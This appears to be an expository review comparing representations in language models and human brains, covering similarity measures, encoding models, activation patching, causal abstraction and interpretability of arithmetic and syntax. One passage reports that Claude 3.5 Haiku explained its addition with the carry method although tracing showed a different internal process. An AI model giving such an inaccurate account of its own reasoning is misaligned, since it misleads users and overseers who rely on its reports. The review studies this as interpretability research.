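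The simple form of CKA can also give pure noise a high score, because it includes the comparison of each item with itself. Random states in a space with very many dimensions are all roughly equally far apart, so any two sets of them have nearly the same geometry. If both systems produce pure noise in p dimensions for n items, their CKA will be about p/(p + n), which is 0.94 for 243 sentences and 4,096 dimensions. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) therefore uses a corrected version that removes this bias.

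### How language models arrange numbers

Several teams have looked for the compressed number line in language models. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave six models prompts such as "5=5, 990=990, 12=12, 103=" and recorded the activations at the last equals sign. The numbers came from groups around 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The team used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the activations varied most, and checked whether the numbers lay in order along it.

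They also estimated how the gaps between successive groups changed. On a logarithmic line, the gap from 100 to 1,000 is the same as the gap from 10 to 100, so the ratio of each gap to the one before is 1, compared with 10 on an evenly spaced line. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random strings of letters as long as the numerals. In the table, an order score of 1 means the items were perfectly in order.

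| Model | Order of numbers | Gap ratio for numbers | Order of letter strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 |

Five of the six models put the numbers in order, with spacing much closer to logarithmic than to uniform. But Mistral and Pythia also lined up the letter strings, which have a length but no numerical value. In Pythia, the gap ratio for letters, 0.53, was almost the same as for numbers. Across such a wide range, larger numerals are also longer, so part of the line in these two models may represent length. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the numbers fit a single line better than the letters did in all six models.

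The spacing also depended on the method. When AlQuabeh and colleagues looked for the direction that best predicted the numbers' plain values, the gap ratios rose to between 1.15 and 14.87. They regard PCA as more faithful to the model's own geometry because it does not use the values. But a space with thousands of dimensions can contain one direction with compressed spacing and another with nearly even spacing. PCA finds the direction with the most variation, which need not be the one the model uses to compare numbers.

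Other results suggest that models combine a number line with something more like spelling. In the similarity ratings from *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, logarithmic distance alone explained an average of about 61 per cent of the variance across six models, and the number of character edits alone explained about 21 per cent. Together they explained 73 per cent. Describing the numbers as strings of characters increased the influence of spelling, and describing them as integers reduced but did not remove it.

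The same mixture appeared in the activations of Llama-3.1 8B, the only model whose internal states the team examined. A probe trained to predict the logarithmic distance between two numbers gave values that correlated at 0.92 with that distance, but also at 0.39 with the edit distance. The mixture sometimes affected decisions. When asked whether 685 or 791 parts per million was closer to 785, a model influenced by spelling might pick 685. On problems of this kind, Llama-3.1 8B chose the number with the more similar spelling 37 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.02 per cent of the time.

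*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* used RSA to test whether the number line has breaks. It compared six models' activations with two theoretical matrices. One contained only logarithmic distances, and the other added a fixed amount whenever two numbers differed in digit count. The matrix with the added distance fitted better in every model, at every middle layer tested. It improved the average correlation by 0.02 to 0.09 for numbers around 10, and by 0.16 to 0.48 for numbers around 100.

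An imaginary boundary at 15 produced no such improvement. An imaginary boundary at 150 produced an improvement of 0.01 to 0.04, which in some models is not much smaller than the effect at 10. In Mistral, for example, the improvement was 0.042 at 150 and 0.060 at 10. Tokenization cannot be the whole explanation, because 9 and 10 are both single tokens in Llama-3, and it still shows the break.

Spelling could explain much of this pattern. Changing 98 into 99 takes one edit, but changing 99 into 100 takes three, so a model that partly represents numbers as strings would put extra distance between numbers on either side of 100. It would also show a small effect at 150, because numbers on opposite sides of 150 always have different tens digits, while numbers on the same side often share one. It would show no effect at 15, because any two numbers from 11 to 19 differ in a single digit. The breaks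 and the blended similarity ratings may therefore both come from representing numbers partly as strings.

People's errors and response times suggest that they also process both the whole number and its digits, but their hybrid code seems to differ from the models'. The compatibility effect in people depends on which units digit is larger. Edit distance carries no information about that, because it treats a change from 4 to 5 and a change from 4 to 9 as equal. There is good evidence that models and people both represent numbers with a compressed line plus something about the digits, but not that they match in any finer detail. Only interventions can show whether the models use this geometry to compare numbers.

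### Do models converge on one representation?

If all capable learners ended up with the same geometry, we would have reason to expect, before testing any particular task, that people and models share it. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow larger and more capable, they converge on a common statistical model of the world, even if one learns from images and another from text. As evidence, they measured how often an item's nearest neighbours in one model were also its nearest neighbours in another. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team left open whether that meant weak alignment or strong alignment with a lot of noise.

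Larger models usually have more dimensions, which can raise uncorrected CKA even when the models' representations aren't converging. By the formula for noise, CKA on 1,000 items would rise from 0.43 to 0.89 as the number of dimensions grew from 768 to 8,192. Counting shared neighbours largely avoids this problem but reveals less about format. The nearest neighbours of 47 are 46 and 48 on both a logarithmic and an evenly spaced line, so two models could have the same neighbours for every number and still space the numbers differently, as the six models in AlQuabeh and colleagues' study appear to.

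Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, extend the idea of convergence to people. No two people have the same neurons tuned in the same way, yet people understand one another. Nastase and colleagues suggest this is possible because speakers of a language learn roughly the same geometry, each with their own neurons. They think language models learn a similar enough geometry from the same language, since the models can hold a conversation with us.

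This explanation is plausible, but successful conversation is evidence about behaviour, so Anderson's proof applies to it. The argument also gives no reason to expect convergence on everything. Learners probably have to agree that a dog is more like a wolf than like a lamp, but they can correctly compare 47 with 52 either by their positions on a number line or by their digits.

### Predicting brain recordings

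An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain recordings from a model's activations. Researchers give a language model the same text that people read or heard, and extract its activations for each word or sentence. They then find a set of weights that turns these activations into the recorded response at one place in the brain. There are usually more activations than sentences, so an ordinary regression would fit the data perfectly and learn nothing. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which chooses the weights w to minimise

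Σ (y − x·w)² + λ‖w‖²,

where y is the response to an item, x is the model's activations for it, and λ sets the penalty for large weights. They fit the weights on part of the recordings and correlate the predictions with the rest.

Many researchers then divide this correlation by the noise ceiling, which is usually low for brain recordings. They may also include nuisance predictors, simple properties such as word length or rate of speech that could produce a good score by themselves. If these predict 10 per cent of the variance and adding the model's activations raises the total to 12 per cent, only the extra 2 per cent is evidence about the model.

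A good score shows that a linear regression can extract information from the model's activations that the brain also encodes. It doesn't show that the model and the brain encode it in the same format. Suppose a brain region represents two-digit numbers on a linear scale, while the digit system uses one activation for the tens digit and another for the units. A regression with weights of 10 and 1 turns 4 and 7 into 47, so the digit system predicts the region perfectly. If the region used a logarithmic scale instead, the best linear prediction would still correlate with its activity at about 0.96 for the numbers from 10 to 99.

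In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best transformers predicted nearly all the explainable variance in some brain recordings of people reading sentences. "Explainable" means relative to the noise ceiling, an estimate of the most any model could predict given the noise in the recordings, so the raw correlation can still be modest.

Parra tested how well results of this kind survive some obvious objections, using a data set that Schrimpf and colleagues and several others had used. Six adults read 243 sentences in a scanner. From brain regions involved in language, Parra kept the 10 per cent of measurement points that responded most consistently, and tried to predict their responses with 19 language models. OPT-2.7B had the best score, 0.65 of the noise ceiling. The ceiling was 0.32, so the raw correlation was about 0.21, which means the model explained about 4 per cent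 of the variance.

The scores held up when Parra reduced the recordings to 50 components, so they did not depend on the number of measurements. They fell by up to 0.4 when Parra removed the models' information about word order. Three transformers with similar architectures and the same kind of training objective, but trained on proteins instead of text, showed no alignment.

The results with protein models rule out the possibility that any trained transformer would predict brain activity as well as a language model does. They don't show which aspect of language matters, because almost anything that distinguishes English words, even a list of the words in each sentence, might predict better than a model trained only on proteins. Removing word order is more informative about which aspect matters, but taking position information away from a model trained with it probably disrupts much of its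 other processing too.

### The L-PACT reanalysis

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much stricter standard. L-PACT, Jia's test, requires a comparison between a model and a brain to pass four gates. It must also survive comparison with severe controls, and replicate across participants and recording sessions. Each requirement scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the final decision is their product:

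G = g₁ · g₂ · g₃ · g₄ · c · ρ.

The gates are g₁ to g₄, c stands for the controls and ρ for replication. A single failure makes the product zero, however high the prediction score is. Jia applied the test to three sets of recordings made while people listened to or watched stories, films or podcasts. Many comparisons looked positive under looser rules, but none passed any of the gates.

| Gate | What the model must do | Positive by a looser rule |
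|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Beat both the nuisance predictors and the best control | 196 of 414 beat the nuisance predictors |
| Relations | Reproduce how brain sites relate to one another better than any control does | 1,224 of 2,304 had some positive similarity |
| Removal | Lose accuracy mainly on the matching brain response when one feature, such as surprisal, is taken out | 2,710 of 4,320 lost some accuracy |
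| Reliability | Come close enough to the agreement between brain recordings, after allowing for controls | 809 reached a quarter of the ceiling |

The severe controls included random numbers that drift as slowly as the real activations, and the model's own activations shifted in time so that they no longer matched the words. The shifted activations should predict nothing about the meaning of a particular word. If they do as well as the real activations, slow changes in the recording could account for the score. Jia classified all 146 comparisons that reached the final decision as explained by controls. Jia concludes only that prediction scores are insufficient evidence of alignment in this sense, not that models and brains are unrelated.

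A test that nothing passes may be too hard, so Jia also tried cases that should pass. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four gates. In the Brain Treebank data set, Jia replaced the language model with brain recordings from one session and compared them with recordings from another session. These passed the relations gate. The same check failed in a second data set, Podcast ECoG, which compared recordings from different people instead of different sessions. Jia did not run these brain-to-brain comparisons through the prediction and removal gates, so nobody has shown that recordings from a real brain could pass the whole test.

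A more basic problem with the negative result is that only 35 of the 414 prediction comparisons had a positive raw correlation between the model's predictions and the recordings. In the rest, the model failed to predict the recordings even before Jia applied controls. The model beat the nuisance predictors in 196 comparisons, but in most of these it must have predicted poorly and the nuisance predictors even worse. Researchers who study encoding models normally start with a positive correlation and ask what explains it. Jia rarely had one to explain, so the results are only weak evidence about whether a solid correlation would survive the controls.

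Jia used recordings and model activations that had already been processed, and extracted no new activations. If that processing had lost information or misaligned the words with the recordings, the error would have affected all later steps. The recordings contained some usable signal, because Jia could detect responses to the start of words and, where the sound was available, to changes in loudness. But these responses are much coarser than the ones a language model is supposed to predict.

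The four failures are also weaker evidence than four independent results would be. The analysis rejected all 4,320 removal comparisons, and the stated reason was that no comparison had passed the prediction gate. A model also had to beat the best of eight kinds of control. If the controls' scores vary randomly, the best of eight will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations above their mean, so a model with a true advantage of one standard deviation would usually lose. Jia found that dropping any one kind of control, or changing how the controls were combined, did not produce a pass. This makes it less likely that the best-of-eight rule explains the overall result, though it could still affect individual comparisons.

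The sample was also narrow. The models were all small, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, and 134 of the 146 final comparisons came from a single set of magnetic recordings. L-PACT is valuable mainly for its controls. Its result is a good reason to ask whether findings from other recordings and larger models would hold up under a time-shifted control, but it doesn't overturn them.

### The case for a common code

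In an October 2026 article in *Neuron*, Nastase and colleagues make the best recent case that brains and language models have something important in common. They argue that both represent language in a population code, where patterns of activity across many units carry the information. In this code, a single unit responds to a mixture of features, and grammar and meaning share the same space instead of occupying separate systems. They contrast this view with theories in which the brain applies rules to discrete symbols.

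Much of the evidence comes from comparing predictors of brain activity, which is more informative than a single score. In one study, researchers used electrodes in patients' brains to record activity during about 100 hours of natural conversation, then predicted that activity from the activations of Whisper, a speech-to-text model. Whisper's early, sound-based activations best predicted areas involved in hearing and articulation, while its later, word-based activations best predicted higher language areas. Both did much better than lists of symbols such as phonemes and parts of speech. Other studies found that activations that reflect a word's context predict brain activity better than fixed codes for each word, an advantage that a simple list of words could not explain.

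The order of processing is also a better basis for comparison than overall accuracy, because a model could contain all the right information but in the wrong order. However, Whisper and a human listener both have to start with sound and end with words, so the task itself would produce some match between their early stages and between their late stages, much as the five colour labels constrained Laakso and Cottrell's networks.

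Encoding models can use a word's code to predict some of the brain activity that occurs before the word begins, which suggests that listeners anticipate the word. But a language model's activations also contain information about earlier words, so the predictions could instead rely on information about those words. The effect persisted when researchers used word codes that don't depend on context, removed highly predictable word pairs and subtracted the influence of earlier words. Researchers still disagree about how far these checks separate anticipation from regularities in the speech itself. Regressions fitted to activity before a word begins also fail to predict activity after it begins, so the listener's brain does not simply activate the upcoming word's code early.

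Nastase and colleagues write that an encoding model alone does not show that the brain uses "a similar architecture or algorithm", and that more specific claims need experiments designed to separate competing models. Jia agrees. Nastase and colleagues do defend the claim that models and brains share a format, a distributed code with many dimensions. Their article is a perspective rather than a systematic review, and some of its central studies are their own.

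Two systems can share a format in this sense and still represent a task very differently. The line system and the digit system, for example, could both spread their codes across thousands of units. Parra's protein models also have a distributed code with many dimensions, but they didn't predict the brain's responses to sentences. The format that Nastase and colleagues describe therefore can't by itself explain why language models predict those responses. Part of the explanation must be what the models learn from text, and an encoding score doesn't measure whether they use that knowledge as people do.

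## What does tracing a circuit inside the model add?

Some language models arrange numbers along a compressed line, but measuring that arrangement cannot show whether they use it to compare numbers. Distance measures and encoding models only describe a model's activations when nobody interferes with them. To find out what an activation does, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's answer changes.

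### Removing and replacing activations

A probe has the same limitation: Laubrock's probes could recognise AI-written text from the models' activations even when the models' own answers could not.

The most direct way to test whether a model uses one of its parts is ablation, which means switching that part off. The simplest version sets the part's activations to zero. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, explain that this can mislead because activations are seldom zero in normal use. The later layers then receive unfamiliar input, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the activations with their average over many inputs disrupts the model less, but an average can be abnormal too. Activation patching largely avoids the problem by inserting activations that the same model produced on a different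 input.

Even a clean ablation shows only that a part is necessary. Cutting a radio's power cable silences it, but the cable doesn't select the station. Ablation can also miss a part that matters, because other parts of the model sometimes compensate for its loss.

Researchers therefore also test whether a set of components is sufficient. For example, a model should follow the opening "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". They run the model on "The key on the cabinet" and save its activations. They then run it on the original opening, but overwrite everything outside the chosen components with the saved activations. If the model still predicts "are", those components are enough to carry the information that the subject is plural. The smallest set that passes this test is the model's circuit for the task. According to Hanna and colleagues, a circuit usually contains no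 more than 5 per cent of the model.

### A patching experiment, step by step

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) uses patching to study filler-gap dependencies. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the word "who" (the filler) is the object of "liked", and the usual place for an object, after the verb, is empty (the gap). The sentence can therefore end there. "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object, such as "her". The two openings differ only in "who" and "that", so the model needs information about which word appeared when it reaches the verb.

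To test one attention head, the researchers run the model on the "who" sentence and save the head's output at "liked". They run the model on the "that" sentence and record the probabilities of "her" and a full stop. Then they run the "that" sentence again, replacing the head's output at "liked" with the saved one. If the head carries the information about the filler, the full stop should become more likely and "her" less likely.

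A log-odds score measures the size of the change:

score = ln [ (P(her) / P(full stop) before the patch) × (P(full stop) / P(her) after the patch) ].

Suppose "her" is ten times as likely as the full stop before the patch, and the full stop is twice as likely as "her" after it. The score is then ln(10 × 2) ≈ 3.0. If the patch has no effect, the full stop remains one-tenth as likely as "her", and the score is ln(10 × 1/10) = 0.

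Kumon and Yanaka repeated the procedure for the attention heads and feed-forward networks of several models. In Pythia 1B, three heads in the middle layers stood out. The scores suggest that feed-forward networks in the early layers process the filler, these heads bring the information to the verb, and later feed-forward networks turn it into a prediction.

They also multiplied the output of the three heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Its accuracy on filler-gap sentences mostly rose or stayed the same. But accuracy also rose on some other constructions, including subject–verb agreement across an intervening phrase, so the heads may carry information about sentence structure in general. Patching can show that a head's output makes the difference between "who" and "that" without showing exactly what the output represents.

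### Shared information that hardly affects the answers

Two systems can share information that neither uses much. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then tested it on another model. On the other model, the probe was right 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome.

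Usama and Chang then removed from the models' activations the directions that the probe relied on, and only 1.5 per cent of the answers changed. This figure comes from the only five problems that all 14 models in the main comparison had solved. Under a looser protocol, which used the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5 per cent changed. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but make little use of it in answering.

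The probe was only about three percentage points better than guessing, so there may have been little shared information to remove. Information about whether an answer will be right is also different from the information used to produce the answer. A student's confidence may predict their mark in an arithmetic test, but removing it would not change most of their sums. The study therefore leaves open whether the models use other information that they share. It does show that a probe can work on two systems without identifying anything important to how either reaches its answers. The same would apply to a probe that worked on both a model and a brain.

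### Causal abstraction

Patching identifies the parts of a network that matter for a task. To claim that the network runs a particular algorithm, researchers also have to say which activations correspond to which step and predict what will happen when they change those activations. Causal abstraction formalizes this requirement: a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the algorithm's variables and on the matching activations always have the same effect on the output.

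An algorithm with one intermediate variable v computes v = f(x) from the input x, then computes its answer g(x, v). To test whether a network implements this algorithm, researchers choose two inputs, a base b and a source s. They run the algorithm on b but give v the value it would have on s, so the answer is g(b, f(s)). They then run the network on b, replacing the activations matched to v with those from s. The network implements the algorithm under that matching if the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report the proportion that agree.

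*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from schoolbook addition, where v records whether to carry a 1. The base problem is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source problem is 18 + 11 = 29, which does not. If the algorithm solves the base problem with the carry value from the source, the answer still ends in 1, but its tens digit is now 2 + 6 = 8, so the algorithm gives 81. If some activations in the network stand for the carry, replacing them with the activations from the source should also produce 81. This is a demanding prediction because 81 is the correct answer to neither problem.

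The same method could distinguish the line system from the digit system in number comparison. Both correctly judge that 47 is larger than 42. If an experimenter takes the units digit from 61 and puts it into the digit system's state for 47, the system will treat the number as 41 and choose 42. The line system has no separate state for the units digit, so the experimenter can only replace the whole position of 47 with that of 61, and the system will still choose that number over 42. Anderson argued that behaviour alone could not distinguish such formats, but interventions can if researchers match the states and variables correctly.

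Finding the match is difficult because a model rarely keeps a variable in a single activation. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, instead looks for a direction in activation space. If b and s now stand for the two inputs' activation vectors, and a is a direction of length 1, DAS replaces b with

b + (s·a − b·a)a.

This moves the base to the source's position along a and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged. Researchers keep the network's weights fixed and adjust a until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible.

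### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers without written working. The researchers found that the model uses parallel paths, rather than a large memorised table of sums or the column method that children learn at school. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another determines the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

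An intervention provides evidence that the last-digit table supplies the last digit of the model's answer. The component for 6 + 9 is also active when the model completes certain journal citations, where the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so the publication year should end in 5. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

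This account of the model would match some hypotheses about people and exclude others:

| How a person might add 36 and 59 | Same method as the model? |
|---|---|
| Estimate the sum and recall that 6 + 9 ends in 5 | Yes, at this grain |
| Add the units, carry 1, then add the tens | No |
| Recall the whole sum from memory | No |
| Add 60 to 36, then subtract 1 | No |

Whether the model matches people depends on how specific the hypothesis is. If the hypothesis is only that people use memorised sums of single digits, the model matches both the first method and the schoolbook method. People probably use several of these methods, so a match with one person on one problem may not hold for another person or problem.

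The circuit also suggests a pattern of errors. When the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. If the estimate is 89 instead, the nearest is 85. A system that adds this way should sometimes be wrong by ten, too high or too low, whether or not the problem needs a carry. Someone who forgets to carry will also be wrong by ten, but always too low and only on problems with a carry. Psychologists could look for either pattern in people who add under time pressure.

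When asked how it got 95, Claude said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the column method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but has to find its own way of doing the calculation. If a psychologist had compared only the explanations, the model would have seemed to add like a person who uses the column method.

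The evidence that the model doesn't use the schoolbook method is strong but not conclusive. Anthropic says that its tools capture only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that they may introduce artefacts. The analysis gives good evidence that the two paths exist, but weaker evidence that the model computes no carry elsewhere, because the tools could have missed a path that does.

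### Applying one intervention to several constructions

Within a single model, researchers can test quite directly whether two tasks use the same representation. They learn an intervention on one task and see whether it works on the other.

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied seven filler-gap constructions, including embedded questions ("I wonder what the lion ate") and clefts ("It was the gazelle that the lion ate"). Many linguistic theories hold that such sentences share an underlying structure despite looking different. They used DAS to find a direction that made Pythia models treat a sentence without a gap as if it had one. They trained this direction on six of the constructions and tested it on the seventh.

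They also included two controls. In one, the model had to make a verb agree with its subject over a similar distance. In the other, it had to choose between the same kinds of next word as in the filler-gap sentences, but based on whether the verb needed an object. A learned direction that only made a full stop more likely would have worked on the second control too. In the one-clause sentences, the intervention affected the filler-gap constructions significantly more than either control at every position tested. The effect was often stronger when the training and test fillers were both animate or both inanimate, and it did not seem to carry over between one-clause and two-clause sentences.

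The transfer was also uneven. According to the summary in *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), interventions learned on frequent constructions, such as questions, tended to work on others. Rarer constructions, such as topicalization ("Actually, the boy the man liked"), mainly benefited from interventions learned on other constructions. The constructions therefore share part of a mechanism, but not necessarily all of it.

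Kumon and Yanaka saw two weaknesses in this evidence. Different attention heads can produce similar activations, so a direction that works on two constructions doesn't show that the same components produced the information. A learned direction can also fit the particular words in its training sentences. When they tested both methods on sentences with new words and templates, the DAS results changed sharply, while the results of activation patching, which needs no training, barely changed. Patching identified the same few heads in all seven constructions, which is better evidence for the main conclusion of the 2025 study.

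Kumon and Yanaka also applied patching to words such as "any" and "ever", which are natural only in certain contexts. For example, "No student has liked any" is a good way to start a sentence, but "The student has liked any" is not. The important components varied across eight such contexts, including negation, questions and conditionals, and they found no single shared mechanism. This negative result makes the positive one more credible because it shows that the test does not find sharing everywhere.

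### Why researchers cannot patch a brain

To run this test between a model and a person, a researcher would have to record the state that represents the filler in one of them, translate it into the other's format and insert it while the other processes a different sentence. The test needs no translation within one model because both sentences use the same activation space. Researchers have neither a reliable way to translate between a model and a brain nor a way to insert the result.

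Hanna and colleagues point out that causal evidence about the human brain is limited. Researchers can study people with brain damage, or briefly disturb a region with magnetic pulses through the skull. Both methods affect large numbers of neurons and resemble ablation more than patching. Optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, is far more precise, but researchers use it only in animals.

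In principle, a researcher could run half of the test by using a regression to translate recordings from a person reading "who" into activations, then inserting these into a model that was reading "that". If the model then behaved as if it had read "who", this would show that the recordings contain information the model can use. But the regression might have put the information into a format the model can use, and the result would not show that the person's brain used the information.

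For now, researchers can only compare models and brains in less detail, for instance by checking which abilities rely on the same parts. Many neuroscientists believe that the human brain has a language network, a set of regions that respond to language but not to arithmetic or music, although others dispute this. Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five language models. They found circuits for five tasks on the form of language, such as subject–verb agreement, and five on its use, such as reasoning.

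The circuits for form shared few parts with those for use, but they also shared few parts with each other, so the models had no single region for form. A circuit for one task involving form could still perform other such tasks better than tasks involving use. Whether the models are organised like the brain therefore depends on whether one compares the circuits' parts or the tasks the circuits can perform.

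### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even inside a model, an intervention may not identify a unique mechanism. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited in Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), found that several circuits in one network can account for the same behaviour, and several algorithms can fit the same circuit. For example, if two attention heads can each bring information about the filler to the verb, a circuit that contains either one may pass the sufficiency test.

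This resembles Anderson's problem but is less severe, because every candidate now has to match the effects of interventions as well as the behaviour. Many of the remaining differences are also too fine to matter. For example, most comparisons with people would count two circuits as one mechanism if they bring the same information to the verb through different heads. A researcher can defend a claim about representation by showing that it holds for every circuit and algorithm that fits the evidence. If all the acceptable accounts of Claude's addition include a separate path for the last digit, we can accept that the path exists without choosing among the accounts.

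### Mappings that are too flexible

A more serious objection is that the mapping between activations and variables can be too flexible. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that the network keeps every input distinct in its internal states and that for every output there is a state that produces it. The mapping can then recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do and return a state that gives the required answer. The network would appear to implement the algorithm even though the mapping had performed the algorithm's computation.

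They also showed that this can happen in practice. In one task, a model reads that two friends, Juana and Kristi, have found a mango. The next sentence begins "Kristi gave it to", and the model has to predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, untrained models matched the algorithm perfectly on test sentences, although they could not do the task at all.

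The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, but in the experiment the learned mappings also worked on new sentences of the same kind. Restricting the mapping is therefore a better reply than objecting that researchers might not be able to learn one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, the match came close to perfect only in a fully trained model, and it improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Researchers can also run the same analysis on an untrained network. If the mapping succeeds there, its success on the trained network is not evidence about what training produced.

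But not every concept has a linear code, so a strict limit to linear mappings may miss real mechanisms, and even a linear mapping can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues trained a linear mapping to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, as in the ungrammatical "The woman next to the counter are". English has no such rule, yet the intervention worked in Pythia 1B. The model has one direction that distinguishes men from women and another that influences the number of the verb. The mapping had joined the two, so swapping values along the first also changed the model's position along the second. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

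The same thing happened with a more plausible algorithm, the schoolbook method of carrying. Using a linear mapping, the team found an apparent carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B, and swapping it changed the model's sums by ten, as the method predicts. But when they removed the two dimensions that the mapping used, accuracy on two-digit addition only fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with about 99.1 per cent after removing two random dimensions. Through the mapping, the team could even use the supposed carry to change sums by amounts other than ten. The model apparently did not need those dimensions to add, even though intervening on them was enough to control its answer.

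A related dispute began in 2024, when Makelov and colleagues argued that some interventions work by activating normally dormant pathways. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention can involve directions with no direct effect on the output and still be faithful to the model. A learned intervention is therefore more convincing if removing the feature impairs the task. It is also more convincing if the feature's normal values already correspond to the outputs that the intervention produces. In the experiment on genuine subject-verb agreement, singular sentences lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and plural sentences lay in the region that produced plural verbs. The sentences for the two parasite features did not show this pattern.

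### From one model to another

A circuit found in one model may not exist in another. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so researchers need some other basis for saying that two models have the same circuit. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five:

| Basis | What the two circuits would share |
|---|---|
| Function | The job they do |
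| Development | The point in training when they appear |
| Position | Their absolute or relative depth in the model |
| Relations | Their connections with other components |
| Configuration | Their place in the space of weights or activations |

He tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, a simple operation that should be useful to any language model. He compared four sizes of Pythia, with nine versions of each size trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Such heads generally appeared after about a thousand training steps, and earlier in the larger models, but their position was less consistent. He measured only where the heads attend, so the results don't show what they contribute to the output.

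In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott notes that neuroscientists face the same problem, because no two brains are identical. They compare cells and circuits by properties such as function, connections and development. Function is the most useful of these for comparing a model with a person, because a layer has no exact counterpart in the brain and the number of training steps has no obvious equivalent in a child's development.

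Claude's method of addition shows that even a simple sum has more than one correct algorithm, so two systems that both add correctly may not use the same one. Usama and Chang found some support in mathematics for the idea that certain tasks have so few solutions that any successful system must use the same one. The models' activations were more similar on mathematics problems that most of them solved, but in the other subjects they were at least slightly more similar on problems that most of them failed. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct algorithms, though they proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

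Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They assume that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. For each model, they make variants by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to its own variant's or to the other model's. If both models use the same algorithm, neither should be consistently closer.

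Their measure, congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of times that a model is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model. Each round has two comparisons, one for each model. Over 100 rounds, a model's own variant might be closer in 110 of the 200 comparisons, which gives a congruity of 0.9. If it is closer in 190, the congruity is 0.1.

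To check the method, they built transformers that use one of six algorithms to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates. They made 100 versions of each, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between versions of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between those four and the other two, so it also reflected how different the algorithms were.

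Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on predicting which person receives something, a task for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. The study of surprisal and reading found that GPT-2 and Pythia assign very similar probabilities to the next word, but they seem to use different algorithms for this task. However, the method depends partly on earlier interpretation, because researchers must know which components belong to the circuit before altering the rest.

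In principle, one could make the same comparison with people by treating individuals as variants of a single human mechanism. A model would pass if its states were as close to one person's as another person's were. But two brain recordings come from similar instruments and have similar noise, which could make them more similar to each other than to a model's activations, even if the model used the same algorithm as people do.

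## How much do we know about the human mechanism?

Researchers can record and replace any activation in an open-weight model and then restore the model exactly, but they can't do this with a person. They infer most of what they believe about human mechanisms from behaviour, coarse brain recordings, and the effects of injury and surgery. Biologists facing such limits often experiment on animals instead, but Kauf (2024), in *The Relationship between Linguistic Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, points out that this isn't an option for language. So we usually compare a mechanism in a model with a theory of the human mechanism, and that theory may be wrong.

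### What the human methods measure

| Method | What it measures | How finely | Causal evidence about the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response times | Time from question to answer | Milliseconds, but one number per answer | None directly |
| Eye movements | Where a reader looks, and for how long | Milliseconds, roughly one word | None directly |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen, which follows neural activity | Millimetres, several seconds | None |
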